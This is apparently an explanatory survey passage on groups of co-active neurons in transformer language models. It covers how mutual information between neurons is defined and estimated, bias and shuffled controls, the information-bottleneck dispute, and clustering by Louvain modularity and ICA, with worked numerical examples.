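# Groups of interacting neurons in language models, and how the mutual information between them changes with model size

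## Neurons, groups and mutual information

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. It contains small components called neurons, from about ten thousand in the smallest models that researchers study to millions in large ones, and each neuron outputs a number at every position in the text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, group neurons that are active together or jointly affect the output. Some describe the relationship between a group's members using mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If mutual information changes regularly with model size, the pattern might show how models organise what they learn. How to interpret the pattern depends on what a neuron is, how researchers form the groups, and which of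 several quantities called mutual information they measured.

### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, and the running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer ℓ as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

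h′ = hₗ₋₁ + Attention(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights over the tokens it can draw on, takes the weighted average of vectors derived from them, and adds the result to the residual stream.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feedforward block) handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix W₁, which produces a much longer vector, applies a nonlinear function σ to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂ to return to the original length:

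a = σ(W₁h′ + b₁)

MLP(h′) = W₂a + b₂

Each entry of a is one neuron, and its value at a token is that neuron's activation. A row of W₁ determines which inputs activate the neuron, and a column of W₂ determines what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Many newer models, including Llama 3, use a gated version in which each neuron's activation is a product of two terms.

Because σ acts on each entry separately, the individual coordinates of a have a meaning that coordinates of the residual stream lack. One could rotate the axes of the residual stream and adjust the matrices to match without changing the computation, but the rotation would change the statistical dependence between two coordinates. The mutual information between two residual-stream coordinates therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, while the mutual information between two neurons is a property of the network.

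Researchers run a body of text through the model and record every neuron's activation at every token, which gives a table with one row per token and one column per neuron. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used about 10 million tokens of The Pile, a public text collection, on language models with roughly 40 thousand to 2 million neurons. For the largest model, such a table has about 20 trillion entries, and the neurons form about 2 trillion pairs. They correlated columns from two different models, whereas work on groups inside one model compares columns of a single table. In both cases the result depends on the text used, so two neurons that both track computer code look unrelated if the text consists of novels.

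### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

The easiest case would be one neuron for each concept, and some neurons come close. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a one-billion-parameter model that is active on the word "return" only in code written in Go. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In an early layer of a much smaller model, Gurnee and colleagues found one that responds to "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other phrases. A researcher who looked only at its strongest activations would have missed this, because 16 of the top 20 in a sample of 10 billion tokens came from German words beginning with "Schönhe".

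The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. A feature is a property of the text that the network represents, such as "this is French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed the idea in very small networks, some of which ended up with both clean and polysemantic neurons, as real models do. Sharing causes interference, which means that a feature's readout also picks up the other features that overlap with it. Interference stays low when features are rare. For example, two features can share a single dimension if one is stored as a positive number and the other as a negative number. A function that sets negative values to zero can then recover each feature well, as long as the two seldom occur together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a purely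 linear readout cannot do this, and leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained.

Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it because they have other possible causes. Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles to each other can be at an angle to the neuron axes. Each feature then affects both neurons, and the two neurons vary together, even though there are enough neurons for both features.

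Studying a feature spread over several neurons requires looking at them together. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that are active on the phrase "social security". Each is also active on many other things, sometimes more strongly, so none of them identifies the phrase alone. But the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed.

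A group can also arise without superposition. An "athlete" feature might consist of separate neurons for footballers, hockey players and so on, with only one active at a time. Three ordinary neurons, for living, female and soccer, might together represent "living female soccer player". Activation records help distinguish the athlete case from superposition, since neurons for alternatives are rarely active together. Gurnee and colleagues concede that the same check fails for the soccer player, because all three neurons are active at once, as they would be under superposition.

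### Neurons or learned features

Many researchers responded to polysemantic neurons by no longer using neurons as the unit of study. Instead, they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Each direction is a learned feature, and many of these features are easier to interpret than neurons. A transcoder applies the same method to an MLP's computation from input to output.

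Two studies from 2026 suggest that neurons were dismissed too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that would keep Llama 3.1 8B choosing the right verb form in sentences such as "The parents are". They replaced the activation of every unit outside the set with its average and checked whether the model still preferred the correct verb. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, where W₂ has already mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons themselves shrank the required set about a hundredfold, and with a better method for scoring each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results. Neurons are therefore comparable to learned features on this task, though the task is narrow. Fuller circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to understand, so Arora,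 Wu and colleagues call for principled ways to cluster them.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined what 13 transcoders had learned from models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. They found many features whose input and output directions both nearly match those of a single neuron. In late layers, these features account for about half or more of all feature activations. When they trained a transcoder twice from different random starting points, most of the features that appeared both times were of this kind. Learned features were still better than neurons at picking out narrow concepts such as specific two-word phrases. The selected feature activated most strongly on the phrase for 75.6% of the phrases tested, while neurons did so for almost none. Neurons were also as clean as learned features only at their highest activations.

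Neurons are therefore a usable unit of analysis, though not always the best one. They are also convenient for comparing models of different sizes, because they don't require training a dictionary for each model. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the share of dictionary features that were neuron-like rose from 3.6% in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to 17.7% in the 27-billion-parameter one. They attributed the rise to larger models having more neurons while the dictionary stayed the same width.

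### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Mutual information is the drop in the entropy of X, on average, once the value of Y is known:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ ( p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

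The second form compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if X and Y were independent.

If we count neurons as either on or off, two neurons, A and B, might each be on at 10% of tokens and on together at 5%.

| | B on | B off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| A off | 5% | 85% | 90% |

Without knowing B, the uncertainty about A is 0.47 bits. When B is on, A is on half the time, so the uncertainty rises to 1 bit. When B is off, at 90% of tokens, A is on only 5.6% of the time and the uncertainty falls to 0.31 bits. The weighted average is 0.38 bits, and the mutual information is the reduction from 0.47 bits, about 0.09 bits. If the neurons were independent, both would be on at 1% of tokens. They are on together five times as often, but knowing B still removes only about a fifth of the uncertainty about A.

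Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero when the variables are independent. It doesn't show whether two neurons tend to be on together or at different times. If A and B were never on together, they would still share 0.016 bits, because seeing one on would rule out the other. Mutual information also cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. Two neurons that are on at 1% of tokens, and always at the same ones, share 0.08 bits, less than the weakly related pair in the table. A low value can therefore mean that two neurons are weakly related or that they are rarely on, and anyone comparing models has to find out which.

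Activations are continuous, so researchers must either group them into bins or estimate mutual information another way, and the choice of method affects the result. Pairwise measurements can also miss synergy, which is information that several neurons provide only in combination.

### Co-activation and causal interaction

Everything in the example concerns co-activation, the statistical dependence between activations over a body of text. Causal interaction is a different matter. To measure it, researchers intervene by ablation: they remove or overwrite a unit's activation and record the change in the output. Writing Δ for that change,

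interaction of A and B = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

Mutual information and interaction can each occur without the other. Two neurons that are both active on French text share a lot of information, but if their contributions to the output simply add up, their interaction is zero. Now suppose neurons A and B turn on independently, so they share no information, but some effect on the output appears only when both are on. These neurons do interact. At a token where both are on, removing either one eliminates the whole effect, and removing both does the same, so the joint change is half the sum of the separate changes.

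Ablating a single neuron can also be misleading. When Gurnee and colleagues set a French-language neuron to zero in the smallest model they studied, the model's prediction error on French text rose by 8%. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the error by 0.2%. The larger model may have other neurons with the same function, or the neuron may matter less there. Distinguishing these explanations would require ablating neurons together, not just recording their activations.

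### Four quantities called mutual information

The formula accepts any two variables, and papers on language models fill it with very different ones.

Mutual information between two neurons compares their columns in the activation table. Claims that neuron groups share more or less information as models grow refer to this quantity.

Mutual information between a neuron and a property of the text measures how much knowing the neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about that property, such as whether a token belongs to a French passage. Researchers use it to choose which neurons to study for a given property. A high value doesn't show whether any other neuron carries the same information.

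Mutual information between a layer and the input treats the layer's whole vector as one variable. *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information* (2025) defines it as I(S;E) = H(S) − H(S|E), where S is a sentence and E is the model's representation of it, and reports that models built only to encode text retain more of the sentence than models that generate text. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) follows a related quantity through the training of OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters and describes an early phase of expansion followed by compression. Neither result shows how the neurons relate to one another, because a layer can retain everything about a sentence whether its neurons are nearly independent or many of them are duplicates.

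Mutual information between stretches of text is a property of language, and a model is used only to estimate it. *L²M* (2025) estimates the mutual information between two parts of a long text, mainly with the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The 70-billion version gives lower values for long texts, and the paper attributes this to the smaller model being a worse estimator. The estimate therefore rises with model size for a reason unrelated to neuron groups. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) measures the same kind of dependence between single characters and warns that a long-range correlation does not imply that distant characters directly depend on one another, since a shared topic could produce it. Similarly, neurons that respond to a common input may be correlated without directly depending on one another.

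### Model families and size

Researchers study the effect of size by comparing models within a family, which share a design but differ in size. Recording activations requires access to a model's weights, so most academic work uses openly released families. Dravid and colleagues used Pythia from EleutherAI, GPT-2 from OpenAI, OPT from Meta and Qwen2.5 from Alibaba, which together range from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters.

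"Size" usually means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the weight matrices. It can also mean width (the length of the residual-stream vector), depth (the number of layers) or the number of neurons, which is the depth times the length of a in each layer. These grow at different rates. Gurnee and colleagues give about 12 thousand neurons for the 70-million-parameter Pythia and about 524 thousand for the 6.9-billion one. The larger model has about a hundred times as many parameters but only about 44 times as many neurons, because each neuron in a wider model has more incoming and outgoing weights. The number of pairs of neurons grows far faster, from roughly 70 million to 137 billion. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of several parallel MLPs called experts, one must also say whether the count covers all neurons or only those in use at a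 given token.

A trend plotted against parameters can therefore look different when plotted against neurons. Width, depth and neuron count usually increase together within a model family, so the plot alone cannot show which of them causes the trend.

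## Estimating mutual information from activations

The formula for mutual information uses probabilities, but a recording of a model's activations is a finite sample. An estimator is a rule for estimating mutual information, in bits, from N recorded pairs of activations. Different estimators make different assumptions about the activations, and their estimates for two weakly related neurons can differ severalfold.

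### Thresholds and bins

The simplest approach treats each neuron as on or off and counts tokens, as in the two-neuron table above. Janik and Witaszczyk (2020), in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*, did this for image networks built with ReLU, a function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. They recorded a 1 when a neuron's input was positive and a 0 otherwise. This captures when a neuron switches but not how strongly it is active. A neuron that is on at every token has an on/off entropy of zero, so its estimated mutual information with other neurons is also zero, even if its activation varies widely. The gated neurons of Llama 3 have no flat region at zero, so any threshold is arbitrary.

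Binning keeps more detail. It divides the range of X into a intervals and the range of Y into b intervals. The plug-in estimate then uses observed frequencies in place of probabilities:

Î(X;Y) = Σ (nᵢⱼ/N) log₂ ( N nᵢⱼ / (nᵢ nⱼ) )

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of tokens in bin i of X and bin j of Y, and nᵢ and nⱼ are the totals for each bin.

With unlimited data, binning can underestimate mutual information but never overestimate it, because merging values never adds information. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, state that the mutual information of two continuous variables is the least upper bound of the values given by all possible binnings. Finer bins can reduce this error, but they leave fewer tokens in each cell. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, note that the plug-in estimate converges to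 the true value if the number of samples goes to infinity first and the bins shrink afterwards. They also prefer bins with roughly equal counts to bins of fixed width. Equal counts are hard to arrange for a ReLU neuron that outputs exactly zero at 90% of tokens, since no boundary can separate those tokens.

### The Gaussian formula

If two activations are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve, their correlation r determines their mutual information:

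I = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

This takes no more computation than a correlation, and it also provides a benchmark for other methods. Shen (2019), in *Mutual Information Scaling and Expressive Power of Sequence Models*, calculated how much information remains when two Gaussian variables are reduced to their signs, which is the same as on/off thresholding at zero. For a small correlation c, the original variables share about c²/2 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) and their signs share about 2c²/π² nats, so thresholding keeps roughly 40% of the information. At high correlations it keeps a smaller share, because two on/off variables cannot share more than 1 bit.

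| Correlation | Bits shared by the Gaussian variables | Bits left after thresholding at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 0.74 |

Neuron activations are often far from Gaussian, and the formula can then overestimate or underestimate mutual information. The two on/off neurons in the earlier example have a correlation of 0.44, for which the Gaussian formula gives 0.16 bits, but they share only 0.09 bits. If one activation is the square of another that is symmetric around zero, their correlation is zero, so the formula gives zero bits even though the second activation completely determines the first.

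### Why counting overestimates

In a finite sample, chance makes some cells fuller and others emptier than they should be, and the plug-in formula treats this unevenness as dependence. The size of the error follows from the error in entropy. Suppose a variable falls into cell i with probability pᵢ, and the observed frequency is pᵢ + δᵢ. Expanding the entropy term to second order gives

−(pᵢ + δᵢ) ln(pᵢ + δᵢ) ≈ −pᵢ ln pᵢ − (1 + ln pᵢ)δᵢ − δᵢ²/(2pᵢ)

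Over repeated samples δᵢ averages zero and δᵢ² averages pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N. Summing the last term over m cells gives −(m − 1)/(2N), so the estimated entropy is too low by that many nats. Mutual information equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where the three entropies have a, b and ab cells. Its bias is therefore

[(ab − 1) − (a − 1) − (b − 1)] / (2N) = (a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N) nats

Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits:

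bias ≈ (a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2)

With 16 bins for each neuron and 10,000 tokens, the bias is 225/13,863, or about 0.016 bits. Two Gaussian neurons with a correlation of 0.1 share only 0.007 bits, so the estimate averages about 0.023 bits, roughly three times the true value. Reducing the bias to a tenth of the true value would take about 220,000 independent tokens. Thresholding has a much smaller bias, about 0.00007 bits at 10,000 tokens, because its table has only four cells.

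The approximation assumes that cells contain a reasonable number of tokens. If the bins are so fine that every token has its own row and column, any two neurons appear to share log₂ N bits, or 13.3 bits for 10,000 tokens.

Researchers can subtract the expected bias or use a less biased entropy estimator. Shen used one that replaces the logarithm of each count n with the digamma function ψ(n), which is close to ln n − 1/(2n). This replacement removes nearly all of the bias derived above, and Shen's method recovered known values quite accurately on artificial binary sequences. Kraskov and colleagues warn that the first correction term alone is often not enough.

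This bias can create a false trend in a comparison of model sizes. Halving the number of tokens doubles the bias, so if a researcher recorded fewer tokens from larger models because they cost more to run, the estimated mutual information would rise with model size even among unrelated neurons.

### Nearest neighbours

Kraskov and colleagues avoid bins by measuring how closely the data points crowd together. Their estimator works as follows:

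1. Plot each token as a point whose coordinates are the two activations.
2. For each point, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where distance means the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps.
3. Count how many other points lie strictly within that distance horizontally (nₓ) and how many do so vertically (nᵧ).
4. Average over all points:

I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(nᵧ + 1)⟩ nats

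If the activations are strongly related, tokens with similar values of X also have similar values of Y. The k neighbours are close by, both counts are small, and the estimate is high. If the activations are independent, few of the tokens with similar values of X also have similar values of Y, and the terms cancel on average. The estimate averaged zero for independent variables in every distribution Kraskov and colleagues tried, although they could not prove that it always does. Averaging zero in this case is an advantage over binning when most neurons are nearly unrelated.

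The derivation assumes that samples are independent and that the density is roughly constant within each small square around a point. Strong dependence between the variables violates the second assumption. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) illustrates this with points from a strongly correlated distribution, which lie along a thin diagonal and leave most of the square empty.

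ReLU neurons cause a different problem when both are exactly zero at many tokens. The nearest neighbour of each such token is at distance zero, so no other point is strictly closer. With k = 1 and 10,000 tokens, the formula then assigns each of these tokens about 14 bits, even if the neurons are independent. Adding a little noise breaks the ties. Other nearest-neighbour methods, such as the one in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019), handle variables that are partly discrete and partly continuous.

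### Trained bounds

Counting joint patterns soon becomes impossible as a group of neurons grows. Twenty on/off neurons have more than a million possible patterns, far more than a sample of 10,000 tokens can cover. Janik and Witaszczyk had this problem with whole layers, so they estimated the joint entropy with a trained classifier instead of counts.

MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimator) and InfoNCE also turn estimation into a training problem. Each trains a neural network T, the critic, to give high scores to pairs of activations from the same token and low scores to mismatched pairs. MINE maximises the expression

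I(X;Y) ≥ E[T(x,y)] − ln E[e^T(x,y′)]

where the first average runs over real pairs and the second over mismatched ones. The mismatched pairs come from shuffling Y. InfoNCE compares each x with K candidate values of y, one of which is its true partner, and measures how far the partner's score stands out.

Both methods are less accurate when the true mutual information is high. With a batch of K samples, InfoNCE cannot return more than log₂ K bits, which is 6 bits when K is 64. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) used batches of 64 on data whose true values ranged from 2 to 10 bits, including text embeddings from the language model BERT. InfoNCE-anchor, a modified version of InfoNCE, gave the estimates closest to the true values.

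The second average in MINE's formula contains an exponential, so a few very rare pairs can dominate it, and a finite sample will often miss them. McAllester and Stratos show that a reliable bound of this type from N samples cannot exceed ln N nats, which is 13.3 bits for 10,000 samples. They also found an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. Their main theorem shows that, without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator can guarantee a lower bound above about 2 ln N + 5 nats, or 34 bits for 10,000 samples. Two neurons rarely share nearly that much information, but two whole layers might share hundreds of bits.

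Trained bounds offer little advantage for single pairs of neurons. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on data with known mutual information and found that none was best in every case. In one to three dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than trained bounds and needed less time and memory. In high dimensions, their distance calculations required too much computation. Trained bounds could work with as few as 500 samples if the true mutual information was low, but they failed when it was high. Generative estimators, which model the distributions, worked better at high values but tended to overestimate when samples were scarce.

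Testing on held-out data makes trained estimates more reliable. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) trained InfoNCE on 9,000 samples, tested it on another 1,000, and added a bias correction, error bars and a rule for marking unreliable fits. Subtracting one estimate from another, for example to find how much information a second neuron adds to the first, also requires care. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) reports that nearest-neighbour estimates can violate the chain rule, the identity that makes such subtraction valid, because the joint and single-variable estimates have different biases.

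### Deterministic layers and the information bottleneck

Estimating the mutual information between a layer T and its input X raises a more basic difficulty because T is normally a deterministic function of X. Once X is known, no uncertainty about T remains, so if we bin the layer's activations, H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) equals the entropy of the binned activations. With a continuous input, halving the bin width generally adds about 1 bit to that entropy for every dimension in which the activations vary, so the true value is infinite and any finite result depends on the bins. With a finite set of distinct texts, the value is finite but uninformative. If each of 4,096 equally likely texts produces a different activation vector in every layer, I(X;T) is exactly 12 bits for every layer, before and after training.

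A long dispute about deep learning depended on this point. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks and tracked I(X;T) using binned activations. They reported that it rose early in training and later fell. They interpreted the fall as compression, meaning that the network discards irrelevant details of the input, and argued that this helps it generalise to new data. Their argument is part of information-bottleneck theory, which describes learning as a trade-off between compressing the input and keeping the information that predicts the output.

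Their networks used tanh, a function whose output lies between −1 and 1. Saxe and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with ReLU and found no compression. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) recounts that a purely linear network also generalised well while I(X;T) rose throughout training. The binning explains how the choice of function could matter so much. As the inputs to tanh neurons grow during training, their activations cluster near −1 and 1, so they fall into fewer bins and the binned entropy drops. ReLU has no upper limit, so larger activations spread over more bins.

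Defenders of the theory disputed the measurements, and *Information Bottleneck* (2021) quotes a reply that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". But *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that both sides relied mainly on binning. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) notes that the original binned values do not correspond to the true ones, which are infinite. Goldfeld and colleagues (2018) made mutual information finite by adding noise to each neuron's output, and linked the compression to the clustering of activation vectors from the same class. On that account, the binned measurements had detected this clustering rather than a loss of information.

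Later results remained mixed. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports one experiment in which ReLU networks compressed when trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but not without it. It also cites evidence that bin size strongly influences the result. *Learning in PINNs* (2024) found that most of the information reached all layers early in training when bins were fitted to each layer's range, but got mixed results with bins of fixed size. The case against a universal compression phase is therefore strong, but it does not rule out compression in particular networks, as *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) observes.

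The mutual information between two neurons is usually finite because neither determines the other exactly, but estimates of it can still depend on the scale of the activations. If activations are larger in a bigger model, bins of fixed width divide them more finely, and the estimate can change even if the relationship between the neurons doesn't. Using bins that each contain the same number of activations removes this effect.

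### Dependent tokens and shuffled controls

The estimators above treat tokens as independent samples, but neighbouring tokens share a sentence, a topic and often a language. In a collection of Wikipedia articles, Shen found that the mutual information between two characters fell roughly as distance to the power −0.3 at distances of about 50 to 1,000 characters, so a tenfold increase in distance only halved it. Shen didn't measure activations, but a neuron that tracks the topic or language of a passage will also stay on or off for long stretches.

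Such runs reduce the evidence in a sample. If 10,000 tokens provide only as much evidence as 1,000 independent ones, the bias with 16 by 16 bins is 0.16 bits rather than 0.016. Taking one token from each of many documents avoids most of this increase.

A shuffled control estimates how much apparent mutual information arises by chance. The researcher randomly reorders one neuron's column of the activation table. This keeps each neuron's set of activations but breaks the pairing between them, so any remaining mutual information comes from the estimator. For 16 by 16 bins and 10,000 independent tokens, the shuffled values average 0.016 bits with a standard deviation of about 0.0015 bits. An unshuffled value of 0.023 bits would be more than four standard deviations above that average, and subtracting the average would leave about 0.007 bits, close to the true mutual information.

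But shuffling individual tokens also breaks up the runs, which makes the control too low. The mutual information between two unrelated neurons that each respond to long passages could easily exceed it. Shifting one column by a long distance, or swapping whole documents, keeps the runs intact and gives a fairer comparison.

### The cost of all pairs

Storing one four-byte number for each of the 2 trillion pairs of neurons in Dravid and colleagues' largest model takes 8 terabytes. Correlations and on/off counts are feasible because a computer can calculate them for many pairs at once by multiplying matrices. With 10 million tokens, this takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, or 11 hours on a chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second. The same method with 16 by 16 bins takes 256 times as long, about four months. Training a critic for every pair is infeasible. *When Does Text Inform?*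 used 500 training steps for each MINE estimate, and even if each pair took only a thousandth of a second, all the pairs would take more than 60 years.

Researchers can restrict the comparison to neurons in the same layer, or screen pairs by correlation and estimate mutual information only for the most strongly correlated. Screening by correlation misses pairs whose relationship is entirely nonlinear. A random sample of pairs gives a good estimate of average mutual information, but it will miss most of the rare, strongly related pairs that make up groups. Testing every pair also produces false matches. If one in a million independent pairs exceeds the cut-off by chance, testing 2 trillion pairs will yield about 2 million false matches.

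### When correlation and mutual information disagree

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) measured both quantities in Llama 3.1 8B. Their units were the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through the model and recorded each unit at the last token, before attention and before the MLP in every layer. They then compared each unit's value at one step with its value at the next. Using one token per passage avoids the problem of neighbouring tokens, but it leaves only 1,000 samples.

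Correlations between successive steps were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. High correlations are expected because each step adds an update to the existing vector. But mutual information fell sharply in the early layers. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the model may spread information over more dimensions and favour simple linear relationships in later layers.

This combination is impossible for jointly Gaussian variables, because their mutual information depends only on the size of the correlation and rises with it. If the correlation rose from 0.8 to 0.95, for example, the mutual information would rise from 0.51 to 1.16 nats. So either the activations are not jointly Gaussian or at least one of the measurements is misleading.

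The activations could depart from the Gaussian case in two ways. The early layers might contain strong nonlinear relationships that later disappear, as Fernando and Guitchounts propose. These relationships would need to have a large effect, because the mutual information given by the Gaussian formula rises through the layers, and this is the lowest value possible at a given correlation when each variable on its own follows a bell curve. Alternatively, a few passages with extreme activations might push the correlation towards 1 while the remaining passages show only a weak relationship.

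A simpler explanation is the way mutual information was estimated. Fernando and Guitchounts used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each data point and adds the bumps to obtain a density. Their printed formula sums density times log-ratio over a grid without multiplying by the area of each cell. Rescaling the activations does not change the true mutual information, but it can change this sum. If the grid stretches to fit the data, doubling the activations at both steps divides the sum by four. Activations in Llama 3.1 do grow with depth, and Fernando and Guitchounts note that mutual information fell as activations grew. Their code may include the area, in which case this explanation fails.

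The paper reports no shuffled control for mutual information, although it uses one for a different analysis. Rescaling every unit to the same spread and repeating the measurement with a nearest-neighbour estimator would show whether mutual information still falls.

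## Grouping neurons that are active together

The most direct way to group neurons from a table of their activations is to measure the dependence between every pair of neurons, link the most dependent pairs in a graph, and look for densely linked clusters. Other methods search the whole table at once. All of these methods detect which neurons are active together, but they don't show whether the neurons causally affect each other.

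### Finding communities in a graph

Each neuron is a node in the graph, and an edge joins two neurons whose dependence exceeds a threshold. The choice of measure affects which neurons are joined. A threshold on mutual information in bits can leave out the edge between two neurons that are always on together if they are rarely on, while a threshold on correlation keeps it. Correlation can also be negative, so a researcher who uses its absolute value may group neurons that are never on together.

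Suppose neurons 1 to 3 respond mainly to French and neurons 4 to 6 mainly to computer code, with these correlations:

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 3 | | | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 | | | | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | | | | | 0.5 |

A threshold of 0.2 leaves seven edges: three among the French neurons, three among the code neurons, and one between neurons 3 and 4. Modularity scores a division of the graph into groups:

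Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) δ(cᵢ,cⱼ)

Here Aᵢⱼ is 1 if an edge joins neurons i and j and 0 otherwise, kᵢ is the number of edges at neuron i, and m is the total number of edges. The last factor is 1 if the two neurons are in the same group and 0 if not. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is roughly the number of edges we would expect between i and j if the edges were random but every neuron kept its own number of them. Adding up the terms group by group gives a simpler form:

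Q = Σ_c [ L_c/m − (d_c/2m)² ]

where L_c is the number of edges inside group c and d_c is the sum of its neurons' edge counts. In the example, each group contains three of the seven edges and its edge counts sum to seven, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 0.36. Putting all six neurons in one group gives 0, and leaving each on its own gives −0.17.

Six neurons have only 203 possible divisions, but thousands of neurons have far too many to check. The Louvain method searches for a good one as follows:

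1. Put each neuron in its own group.
2. Visit the neurons in turn, and move each to the neighbouring group that raises Q the most, if any does. Repeat until no move helps.
3. Replace each group with a single node and repeat the process on the smaller graph.

Adding a lone neuron i to group C changes Q by kᵢ,C/m − kᵢd_C/(2m²), where kᵢ,C is the number of edges between i and the group. Joining neuron 1 to neuron 2 raises Q by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for joining it to neuron 3, so it joins neuron 2. Neuron 3 has two edges to that pair and joins it, because this raises Q by 0.16, compared with 0.05 for joining neuron 4. Adding neuron 4 to the French group would lower Q by 0.07, so it pairs with neuron 5 instead. Neuron 5 then moves to join neuron 6, because this raises Q slightly more than staying with neuron 4. On the second pass, neuron 4 joins them. Merging the two groups would reduce Q to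 0, so the search ends with the French and code groups.

The score depends on the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.4 removes the edge between neurons 3 and 4 and increases Q to 0.5, although the neurons are the same. A positive score also doesn't prove that groups exist. If six neurons form a ring, each linked only to its two neighbours, there are no natural groups, but cutting the ring in half gives a Q of 0.17. Louvain searches many possible divisions for one with a high score, so it finds positive modularity even in random graphs, and the amount depends on the size of the graph. A score therefore has to be compared with a null model, such as the same analysis on shuffled activations.

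### Independent component analysis

Louvain assigns each neuron to a single group, which is a poor fit for polysemantic neurons. Independent component analysis (ICA) allows groups to overlap. Neuroscientists use it on functional MRI scans, which track blood oxygen in many small volumes of the brain called voxels. They treat each voxel's signal as a weighted sum of a few hidden sources. A functional network is the set of voxels with large weights on one source, whose signals therefore tend to rise and fall together.

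The same model applies to an activation table:

X = AS

If X has a row for each neuron and a column for each token, then each row of S gives the strength of one source at every token. Each column of A gives every neuron's weight on one source, and the neurons with the largest weights form that source's network. Each row of A gives one neuron's weights on all the sources. For example, if one neuron follows a French source, another follows a code source and a third follows the sum of both, their rows of A are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), so the third neuron belongs to both networks.

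Only X is known at the start, and many combinations of A and S would reproduce it. ICA selects the combination whose sources are as close to independent as possible. The common FastICA algorithm first whitens the data, recombining the signals so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Whitened data remain uncorrelated when rotated, so correlation cannot determine the sources. FastICA therefore looks for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian, because a mixture of independent signals is usually closer to Gaussian than the signals themselves.

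This search approximately minimises the mutual information between the sources, so if a researcher later finds that the sources behind different networks share little information, that result is partly due to the method. The researcher also chooses the number of sources in advance.

### Functional networks in language models

*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied ICA to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ChatGLM3-6B-base. The analysis used the coordinates of each MLP's output, after W₂ has mixed the neurons. GPT-2 has 9,216 of these coordinates in total. The resulting groups are therefore groups of output coordinates, not of neurons in the sense used here.

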